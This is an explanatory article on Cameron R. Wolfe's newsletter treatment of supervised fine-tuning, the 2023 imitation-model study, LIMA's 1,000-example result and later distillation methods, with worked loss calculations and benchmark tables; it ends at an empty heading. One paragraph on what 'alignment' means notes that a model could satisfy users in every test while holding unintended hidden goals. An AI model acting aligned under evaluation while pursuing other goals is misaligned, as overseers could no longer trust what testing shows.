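# Cameron R. Wolfe on supervised fine-tuning, LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

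## Wolfe's newsletter and its explanation of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has already learned to continue text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Cameron R. Wolfe, a machine-learning researcher, explains SFT and other methods in the newsletter Deep (Learning) Focus. In posts from 2023, Wolfe argued that a model gains most of its knowledge before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge when interacting with people. The posts drew on two papers from May 2023. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" evaluates models of several sizes fine-tuned on ChatGPT's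 output.

If knowledge comes from the first stage of training, a developer who wants a more knowledgeable model should improve that stage, because extra fine-tuning examples will add little to what the model knows.

### Wolfe and the newsletter

Wolfe did a PhD in computer science at Rice University from 2020 to 2023, researching ways to make deep learning more efficient and practical. One was pruning, which removes weights from a large neural network while keeping its performance. Wolfe's personal site, *Leveraging AI to solve practical problems at scale…*, lists industry jobs during and after the degree at Salesforce, the data-labeling company Alegion, and then Rebuy, which sells product-recommendation software to online shops. Wolfe was Director of AI at Rebuy when the 2023 newsletters appeared and moved to Netflix in 2024. The author note to *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, a post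 from early 2026, lists Wolfe as a Senior Research Scientist at Netflix.

The newsletter began as private notes. In Stack Overflow's *Balancing a PhD program with a startup career (Ep. 576)*, a podcast interview recorded in June 2023, about two weeks before the dissertation defense, Wolfe described forgetting papers almost immediately after reading them without spending fifteen minutes writing a summary. The summaries piled up in Google Docs, and Wolfe cleaned them up into survey articles, first on Medium and later on Substack. The newsletter had a little over 4,000 readers at the time of the interview, and by May 2026 Wolfe had more than 51,000 subscribers.

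In a typical post, Wolfe covers a handful of papers on one subject, gives the background, goes through the experiments with frequent quotation, and closes with a few takeaways. Wolfe ran none of the experiments behind the 2023 argument, so readers have to infer Wolfe's own opinion from the framing: what comes first, which results Wolfe repeats, and where Wolfe hedges. The hedging is not always consistent. Midway through *Data is the Foundation of Language Models*, a post from mid-2023, Wolfe writes that most of a model's knowledge "seems to come from pre-training". Wolfe sounds surer in the closing remarks, dropping the "seems" and listing the claim as one of two major conclusions, under the LIMA paper's name for it, the superficial alignment hypothesis.

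### The training pipeline

Wolfe describes language model training as a sequence of stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining. The model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that developers sample from a very large collection. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. In 2023, pretraining datasets ranged from about half a trillion to two trillion tokens.

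Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't necessarily useful. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since lists of similar requests occur in text, but it doesn't answer the request. Wolfe makes the same point more generally in *The Story of RLHF*, where he says that a model that has only been pretrained has a vast amount of knowledge but still generates repetitive, uninteresting output.

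Wolfe calls the next stage the alignment process. It consists of SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or the two in sequence. OpenAI established the practice of doing both with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Researchers now usually use the term "post-training" for everything after pretraining, and Manning's textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-tuning* still gives SFT as the standard first step.

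The last stage is fitting the model to a particular use. Wolfe gives developers two options, which they can combine. They can fine-tune the model again on text from a specialized field such as medicine or law, or they can write a better prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, a technique called in-context learning. Wolfe told Stack Overflow that newcomers often confuse the two. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters (its weights, the numbers learned in training), whereas a prompt only adds context. Fine-tuning usually gives better results on the chosen task, but a model tuned to classify sentences, for example, may no longer handle the thousands of other tasks that the general model could.

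Pretraining, SFT and fine-tuning for a specialized field all use the same training objective, next-token prediction. They differ in the text developers use, how much of it there is, and what the model already knows at the start. Nothing in the mathematics of SFT prevents a model from learning new facts, so only experiments can support the claim that in practice it mostly learns style and format at this stage.

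### What Wolfe means by alignment

Wolfe writes that to align a model is to "train it to replicate behavior desired by a human user". Wolfe's *The History of Open-Source LLMs*, written soon after Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, gives examples of such behavior, such as following instructions, avoiding harmful output, not lying, and producing something interesting or creative. The RLHF post describes alignment in terms of criteria that developers choose in advance, commonly helpfulness, safety and factuality.

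This definition of alignment concerns a model's output. Much writing on AI safety uses the same word for a harder problem, whether the goals a system acquired in training match the ones its makers intended, including goals that don't show in ordinary use. A model could behave as users wish in every test and still not be aligned in that second sense. Wolfe's posts on SFT don't address this problem. When Wolfe reports that 1,000 examples can align a model, the claim is that its responses look the way users want, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence about hidden goals.

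The definition also combines qualities that training may affect very differently. A polite tone and a habit of answering the question are matters of form, while factuality depends at least partly on what the model knows. A training method could do well on form but badly on factuality, and an evaluator who asks people only which response they prefer may not notice.

### Supervised fine-tuning step by step

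Developers first collect prompts of the kind they expect from users and obtain a good response to each. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from users of its programming interface and from about 40 people it had screened and hired. Those 40 people also wrote the responses, producing more than 13,000 pairs. Other teams filter material from question-and-answer websites or get the responses from an existing model. Software then joins each prompt to its response and converts the combined text into a single sequence of tokens.

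Then the model processes the sequence. At each position in the response it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response tokens that came before. The training software looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the example and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model found the example unlikely:

**Loss = −Σ log p(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)**

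The sum is over the tokens of the response, and the logarithm is natural. A token adds nothing if the model gave it probability 1, and its contribution grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Wolfe calls this quantity the negative log-likelihood of a fixed dataset. That the dataset is fixed matters in Wolfe's later comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning.

Suppose the prompt is "My laptop has frozen" and the example response is "Try restarting it", with each word counting as one token.

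| Correct token | Probability the model gave it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| restarting | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| it | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Total | | 4.61 |

The loss is 4.61, or 1.54 per token. Multiplying the probabilities first gives the same total: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, the chance that the model would have written this exact response, and −log 0.01 is 4.61. Half of the loss comes from the last word. The model may have given "your" or "the" a higher probability, and either would have made a good start to an answer, but the loss counts only the word in the example. When the model predicts the third word, its input includes "Try restarting" from the dataset, even if it would have begun differently on its own, so during SFT it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

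The last step is to change the weights. In the podcast interview, Wolfe explained without formulas that the loss measures how good the predictions were, and that the chain rule of calculus gives the direction in which to nudge every parameter to reduce the loss. For this loss, the upward push on the correct token's raw score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, equals one minus the token's current probability. So "it" gets a push of 0.9 and "Try" a push of 0.5, and the scores of all the competing tokens go down. If training moved the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the loss would drop from 4.61 to 2.63. In practice, developers average over a batch of examples, take a small step, repeat with the next batch, and often go through the whole dataset several times.

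Most training software reports the average loss per token, since a total would make long responses look worse than short ones merely for being long. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* also uses this average and encourages practitioners to look at the values on the loss curve as well as its direction. In its example, the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.8. Undoing the logarithm shows that the typical probability of the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from about 10 percent to about 17 percent.

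The formula above leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss, as developers often do. Users will supply the prompts, so the model doesn't need to learn to generate them. Prompts can also be much longer than responses. If someone pastes in a ten-page contract and asks for a two-sentence summary, a loss over the whole sequence would mostly train the model to predict the contract's text. The model still receives the full prompt as context when the loss omits it. Some developers instead compute the loss over the whole sequence, as in pretraining.

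### Cheap to run, hard to feed

Wolfe (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT) with Large Language Models*, put the computing cost of pretraining at several hundred thousand dollars and that of fine-tuning at several hundred dollars or less, a ratio of about a thousand to one. These rough figures suit the smaller open models of the time, and the largest models cost far more to pretrain. Still, one would expect a gap of this kind from the amounts of data. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, then used 27,540 high-quality examples in the main round of SFT. Even at a generous thousand tokens per example, one pass through that set is less than a fifty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

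By the time of the 2024 article, anyone could download a capable pretrained model such as Llama 2, Falcon or MPT for free, often with permission for commercial use, and fine-tune it for the cost of a cheap laptop. Fine-tuning also takes little code. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* provides the procedure as a ready-made component, and its introductory example trains a small Qwen 3 model.

Wolfe calls SFT simple for these reasons, but nearly always adds that the results depend on the dataset. The loss has no separate measure of quality and treats every response in the dataset as correct, so the model learns to imitate careless answers as readily as careful ones. Wolfe quotes OpenAI's earlier work on summarization to point out a related mismatch. Training maximizes the likelihood of text that people wrote, while developers want text that people would judge to be good. The two nearly coincide if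 the writers are excellent, but good responses are hard to write from scratch, the quality of annotators' work varies a lot, and no annotator can write an answer beyond their own ability.

That reasoning seems sound, but it shows only that bad examples will do harm. The 2023 papers offered something new on how many good examples a developer needs and whether a larger set would add knowledge as well as polish.

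RLHF addresses this mismatch. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and human annotators rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given response. They then adjust the language model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally PPO, so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. Ranking responses is easier than writing them, and people can often recognize a better answer than they could have written. However, RLHF is more complicated to run than SFT and can need a lot of feedback. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2.

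Few open-source developers in early 2023 could afford that. According to Wolfe, most relied on SFT alone, using public datasets. For many, the quickest way to get thousands of fluent responses was to collect them from ChatGPT.

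## Imitation models and "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs"

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had licensed for research only, leaked online. The same month OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. Developers who wanted an open alternative could now fine-tune a good base model on ChatGPT's answers. Researchers call the result an imitation model. If imitation worked, any company that sold access to a model would also give its customers the means to copy it.

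### Four cheap copies

Wolfe describes four of these models, all based on LLaMA. One of them, Stanford's Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 human-written examples and spent under $500 having OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter (7B) LLaMA on these took three hours and cost under $100. Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. Taori and colleagues also warned that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

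According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), its developers fine-tuned the 13B LLaMA for about $300, using about 70,000 conversations they got for free from ShareGPT, a website where users post their ChatGPT dialogues. They advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a note at the asterisk that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total of 638 was 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. Wolfe gives this as 92 percent of GPT-4's quality, but GPT-4 was judging Vicuna against ChatGPT. The scoring was also generous, since plain LLaMA, which often fails to follow instructions at all, got 74 percent of Vicuna's score when GPT-4 compared those two.

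To train Nomic AI's GPT4All, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (*GPT4All*, 2023) collected about a million answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo in a week and kept 437,605 after removing refusals, malformed text and very short replies (Wolfe puts the training set at over 800,000). Development cost about $1,300, and the final training run about $100 more. Koala, from UC Berkeley, combined Alpaca's data with ShareGPT conversations and several other dialogue collections. Wolfe reports that evaluators found Koala equal to or better than ChatGPT in many cases.

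### Testing the copies

Koala's seven authors and a colleague then tested the approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5B parameters) and LLaMA (7B and 13B) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

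About 70 crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using larger base models continued to improve them.

Imitation models looked much worse on benchmarks with known answers. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a later version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added school mathematics and news summarization. More imitation data did little to improve scores on knowledge,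 programming and mathematics, and sometimes lowered them. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

The conference version also compares broad imitation, using the mixed dataset above, with imitation of a single task:

| Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | Summarization, 7B | Summarization, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
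| Single-task imitation | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions and 39.9 on summarization, where the score measures word overlap with a reference summary. Increasing model size from 7B to 13B parameters added three to five points on Natural Questions in every comparison. Broad imitation lowered accuracy so much that the 13B imitation model answered fewer questions correctly than the 7B model without imitation training.

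That drop may reflect the form of the models' answers rather than lost knowledge. Natural Questions counts exact matches, so a model trained on chatty replies may know an answer and still fail to give it in the required form. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks. This objection applies less to MMLU, which they scored by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, and broad imitation didn't help there either. It did help with summarization, raising the 7B model's score by about 6.5 points, nearly as much as training on summaries alone, though Gudibande and colleagues call the improvement slight.

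The comparison of base models also has a weakness. GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in pretraining data as well as size, and the researchers treat size as a stand-in for overall quality. The comparison supports their advice to build better base models, but it can't separate the effect of scale from that of better data.

Nomic's figures point the same way, although its developers had no interest in debunking imitation. Anand and colleagues list average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks as of August 2023:

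| Imitation model | Its score | Score of its LLaMA base |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| GPT4All 7B | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| Koala 13B | 62.0 | 63.0 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 75.7. Alpaca, which had tied with it in the students' comparison, closed about a tenth of the gap between its base model's score and that of text-davinci-003.

### Style without accuracy

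The crowd workers liked the imitation models because the answers looked like ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues found that when ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 percent of the time. That nearly matched a second answer from ChatGPT, which used a list 83 percent of the time. The tone was even easier to learn. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of LLaMA's answers authoritative, compared with 99 percent for the model trained on 20 million tokens.

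In one example, a user asks how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. ChatGPT explains, mostly correctly, that they add a second network, the critic, whose estimates make learning more stable. The imitation model's reply has the same structure: an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. But it states that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. The researchers marked the reply as completely inaccurate. A crowd worker with no background in the subject would have trouble telling which reply was more accurate.

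The study's design may have made this worse. The researchers left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, which removed some of the questions where a wrong answer would be easiest to expose. Using GPT-4 as a judge didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Vicuna's 92 percent came from the same kind of judge. The result is a reason to be cautious about LIMA too, since its developers also relied on crowd workers' preferences.

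The style that the imitation models picked up from ChatGPT included its habit of declining questionable requests, as well as its lists and tone. Their output also became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew. Imitation is therefore useful to a developer who wants these behaviors, even if it adds nothing to the model's knowledge.

### Copying one task

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. For Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten sample questions with answers and had it generate 6,000 similar pairs. Fine-tuning on these pairs closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the 7B model and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the 13B model.

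Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer briefly with what LLaMA already knew, rather than from new knowledge, because 6,000 short pairs contain few of the facts that the benchmark tests. Some overlap is possible, though, since the sample questions came from the benchmark's validation set. Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning in general as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge. They credit the idea to John Schulman, who led work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI.

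Schulman's argument also predicts harm from imitating a stronger model. Suppose ChatGPT's answer contains a date that LLaMA never learned. The SFT loss still pushes LLaMA to produce that date with confidence. After many such examples, the model may learn to guess a plausible date whenever someone asks for one. Gudibande and colleagues offer this as an implication of their results but didn't test it separately.

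### A softer conclusion at ICLR

In the May 2023 abstract, Gudibande and colleagues write that "model imitation is a false promise" and that only an "unwieldy amount" of imitation data or a more capable base model could close the gap to ChatGPT. They softened this in the ICLR abstract, writing that imitation "can be useful for training models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs" but falls short of its full promise. In the introduction, they changed the prediction that matching ChatGPT broadly "would require" enormous datasets to say that it "may require" extremely large ones.

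The two versions differ mostly in emphasis. In the body of the May version, Gudibande and colleagues had already called imitation highly effective for a developer who has a powerful base model and wants to avoid paying for annotation. Their main advice in both versions is to work on better base models. Readers who know only the first abstract will judge imitation more harshly than the experiments support.

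### Wolfe's reading and Orca

In 2023, before the ICLR version appeared, Wolfe took the moderate position that imitation is useful in practice, but only with a large and varied dataset whose answers include detailed explanations. A better base model will also improve the results of any fine-tuning that follows. Wolfe still calls imitation a shortcut and argues that open models would need serious investment in alignment to rival proprietary ones.

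Wolfe isn't sure whether imitation is a form of alignment, writing in the main text that it "arguably" is and in a footnote that it could also be considered generic fine-tuning or a variant of instruction tuning. Wolfe defines alignment as training a model to behave as users want, and imitation fits that definition fairly well, since the imitation models followed instructions better and produced less toxic text. But the developer is copying another company's decisions about what users want, along with the mistakes of that company's model.

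Wolfe's main evidence that imitation can work with better data is Orca, a 13B LLaMA model that Microsoft researchers introduced in June 2023. They fine-tuned it on 5 million examples from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. Earlier datasets mostly paired a prompt with a bare answer. The researchers added instructions asking the teacher model to explain its answer or work through the problem step by step, so that Orca could learn from the reasoning as well as the answer. Collecting the data took several weeks because OpenAI limited how fast they could query its models.

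According to Wolfe, Orca did far better than earlier imitation models and considerably narrowed the gap to proprietary ones, though GPT-4 still beat it consistently. Gudibande and colleagues had named far more data of higher quality as one way forward but doubted whether anyone could feasibly collect enough, so Orca's result partly answers their doubt without refuting them. Orca's developers changed both the amount of data and the kind of answer, so its overall success can't show how much the explanations contributed.

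### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Training one model on another's output, which researchers call distillation, is now a standard part of building frontier models. DeepSeek's case is the closest to the imitation models of 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports fine-tuning six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5B to 70B parameters, on 800,000 examples. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method as plain SFT on reasoning written out by DeepSeek's R1 model, so the loss was the same as Alpaca's. The examples were very different, at up to 32,768 tokens each, compared with 2,048 for Vicuna, and the student models were much stronger to begin with. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it wasn't limited to the answers a competitor chose to show.

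Many developers have since moved to on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own response, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every position. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured by the reverse KL divergence:

**Reverse KL = Σ p_student(token) × log [p_student(token) / p_teacher(token)]**

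The sum is over the vocabulary. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.51. It is zero when the two distributions match. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which never happens when it trains on a fixed set of ChatGPT answers. Nobody could have used this method with ChatGPT in 2023, because OpenAI didn't reveal the model's token probabilities.

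Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning on an 8B model. Distillation gave higher scores on all six benchmarks and took 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. For two of the benchmarks, the report also gives how often at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. Distillation raised that figure by about 3 points, while reinforcement learning didn't raise it. The gain is small, but it suggests that a student can learn to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

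*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more recent procedure with many teachers. DeepSeek's researchers train separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and combine them in one model through on-policy distillation. Developers do this because skills gained in one round of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next. Hugging Face points out that the teachers in such schemes are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. This avoids the gap in pretraining between teacher and student that Gudibande and colleagues blamed for the failure of the 2023 imitation models.

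Some labs may still be copying competitors' models. Finbarr Timbers, a researcher then leaving the Allen Institute for AI, said in a 2026 Interconnects podcast episode (*Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*) that he suspected Chinese labs were distilling both their own specialist models and the leading closed models.

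## LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis in Wolfe's account

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 carefully chosen examples and used no RLHF. Developers of imitation models, by contrast, had collected as many of ChatGPT's answers as they could afford. The researchers, most of them at Meta AI, wanted to measure how much of a chatbot's quality comes from pretraining and how much from later training. LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is also the name of the model. Zhou and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023.

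### Choosing a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied as much as possible and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from community websites and wrote or adapted the other 250:

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
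| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to cooking. The researchers adjusted their sampling so that the largest sites wouldn't dominate, then took highly rated questions and the top answer to each. On wikiHow, they picked a category and then an article. They also used one example from each of 50 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing.

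The researchers also worked to make the responses uniform. They automatically discarded Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". They selected the Reddit stories by hand, because voters there often prefer a joke to a useful reply. In their own responses they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it, since early trials suggested this improved the model's output. Thirteen of their prompts asked for something harmful or offensive, and in response they declined at least part of each request and explained why.

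Training used the ordinary SFT loss and made 15 passes through the dataset. The model's predictions of held-out Stack Exchange text got worse during training, normally a sign that a model is memorizing its examples, but ChatGPT's ratings of its responses went up. This can happen because the loss measures only how well the model predicts an example's exact wording. The researchers therefore ignored the held-out loss and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by hand, judging its responses to 50 reserved prompts.

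### How LIMA compared with other chatbots

The main test used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two responses and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA's response was equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. The figure was 58 percent against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and 65 percent against DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that had supplied Alpaca's training data.

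These percentages combine wins and ties. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI*, lists the wins and losses separately, and the remainder gives the ties:

| Opponent | LIMA better (%) | Neither significantly better (%) | Opponent better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 |

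The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because Zhou and colleagues trained their own version of it from the same 65B LLaMA as LIMA, using Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA was trained on only 1,000 examples and won twice as often as it lost. Its win over DaVinci003 impressed them because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. However, DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

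Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 random responses themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, while 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Seven of the 50 prompts had no similar training example, so the researchers added 13 more unfamiliar ones, for a total of 20. One asked for a stand-up routine about a Californian power company in the style of George Carlin. Of the 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. The failure rate was 20 percent, compared with 12 percent for the original 50, but the samples are too small to show whether the difference is real.

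None of the 1,000 examples was a multi-turn conversation. In ten live conversations, LIMA often referred back correctly to earlier messages, but 15 of its 42 replies failed, and six conversations went wrong within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 sample dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again. This time, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent.

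Adding just six examples with formatting requirements had a similar effect. LIMA couldn't reliably follow a request that specified the parts of an answer until it was trained on these examples. It then wrote a marketing plan for a coffee shop under the five headings the user had asked for, though no training example was a marketing plan. The researchers checked this on only a few prompts.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

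Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time, to learn which properties of the dataset mattered. They trained the 7B LLaMA, usually on 2,000 examples because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

Removing the filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the average grade by half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange data also did significantly better than wikiHow, whose answers are good but whose prompts all ask how to do something. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to diversity but concede that the two websites may differ in other ways. This is slightly awkward because wikiHow articles are so long that they make up about half of the response text in LIMA's own dataset. Increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold didn't improve the grades.

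The grading instructions limit what these results can show. A response had to use headings, bullet points or numbered lists to earn a 6. The filters kept lists while removing short and chatty answers, so the grader was partly rewarding the style that the filters had selected. None of the six grade descriptions mentioned whether the information was correct, so a larger dataset could have made the model more accurate without raising its grade.

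### One hypothesis, three claims

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Helpful answers are a small part of the text a base model can produce, and on this view fine-tuning teaches the model to stay within that part. The researchers infer from this that "a rather small set of examples" is enough to tune a pretrained model.

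That makes three claims, which could be true or false separately:

- **Knowledge:** what a model knows and can do comes almost entirely from pretraining.
- **Format:** alignment selects a style of response from those the model can already produce.
- **Small data:** a small set of examples is therefore enough.

The experiment directly tests only the small-data claim, but Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA's success with so few examples "strongly supports" the whole hypothesis. The result is some evidence for the hypothesis, which predicts it, but other theories predict it too. For example, a strong base model might acquire new skills from very few examples, in which case a small dataset would be enough even though the model learned more than format during alignment.

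LIMA's fine-tuning dataset is so small that the model's knowledge almost certainly came from pretraining. The dataset has about 750,000 tokens, while Wolfe gives LLaMA's pretraining text as 1.4 trillion, nearly two million times as much. A thousand examples could hardly contain the facts needed to answer 300 unrelated prompts. But the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining is about language models in general, including those that developers fine-tune on millions of examples, and an experiment with a tiny dataset can't show that a huge one would add no knowledge.

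The format claim is harder to test because the paper gives no rule for separating a format from a capability. Holding a conversation could be either. Zhou and colleagues take the improvement after 30 dialogues as a sign that the base model could already converse, which is plausible because 30 examples are too few to teach conversation from nothing. But if every skill that appears quickly counts as one the model already had, no fast improvement could be evidence against the hypothesis.

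### Wolfe's reading

Wolfe considers alignment important, despite the word "superficial" in the hypothesis's name. Wolfe opens *Data is the Foundation of Language Models* by asking what made recent models so much more impressive than earlier ones, and names alignment as an especially important advance. Wolfe says alignment mainly teaches a model "steerability and correct behavior or style". Steerability is how readily the model does what a prompt asks.

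Wolfe summarizes different parts of the hypothesis at different points in the post. Midway through, he writes that it "simply states" that a model can learn alignment from little data if the examples are good and varied, which is the small-data claim. In his closing remarks, he combines the knowledge and format claims. A reader could easily take LIMA's results with 1,000 examples as direct proof of that broader statement.

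Wolfe also has evidence for the knowledge claim from outside the paper. Announcing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process". RLHF didn't improve its exam results and, without active effort, made them worse. Post-training steered the model, and the base model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". This evidence is useful because OpenAI compared the same model before and after RLHF on questions with known answers. OpenAI also had far more feedback data than Zhou and colleagues, and no stake in their hypothesis.

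Wolfe doesn't discuss two other findings in the announcement. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell true statements from popular falsehoods, but after RLHF the gap was large. The base model was also highly calibrated, meaning its confidence closely matched its chance of being right, and post-training made it less so.

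Neither finding refutes the knowledge claim. A base model may have learned both a fact and the myth that contradicts it, since people write down both, and RLHF may train it to state the fact. But stating the fact rather than the myth involves more than format, and so does calibrating its confidence. OpenAI's word "steering" describes these changes better than "style" does.

Wolfe concludes that the quality of alignment data matters more than its quantity. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that extra imitation data brought little benefit, so Wolfe sees two ways to improve a model, which are to build a better base model or to improve the alignment dataset. LIMA is Wolfe's main example of the second approach, and the comparison with Alpaca 65B supports it well because both models had the same base.

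The quantity ablation supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers only added more Stack Exchange questions. Adding 30 examples of a kind the dataset lacked noticeably changed the model's behavior, so new kinds of examples can help even if more of the same kind don't. Wolfe lists diversity next to quality in the closing remarks, but the post's heading for the argument, "Quality > Quantity", leaves it out.

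In a later post, *A Guide for Debugging LLM Training Data*, Wolfe still treats dataset quality as the main thing that separates success from failure in training. He adds that most changes developers make to improve a model are changes to its data. He argues this from everyday practice, without invoking the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Setting LIMA apart from the imitation models

LIMA and the imitation models are all LLaMA models trained with SFT and no RLHF, and all did well in evaluations by crowd workers. Wolfe attributes the greater effectiveness of LIMA's approach to its varied, high-quality dataset. Part of Wolfe's evidence for the value of such data is how well LIMA generalizes. The imitation models improved mostly on tasks that their training data covered, whereas LIMA did almost as well on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. In a footnote, Wolfe calls this a testament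 to high-quality alignment data.

The evidence that LIMA generalizes better than imitation models is thin. Gudibande and colleagues measured generalization with benchmarks, while the evidence for LIMA is 20 responses graded by its own developers. Nobody tested both kinds of model on the same unfamiliar tasks. The base models also differed. LIMA's had 65B parameters, five times as many as the largest imitation model in Gudibande and colleagues' study, which found that only a larger base model reliably improved results. LIMA may therefore generalize better mainly because of its pretraining. That would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis but weaken Wolfe's argument that careful data selection explains the difference. Grading Alpaca 65B on the same 20 prompts would have helped to show which explanation is right.

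### Crowd workers and missing benchmarks

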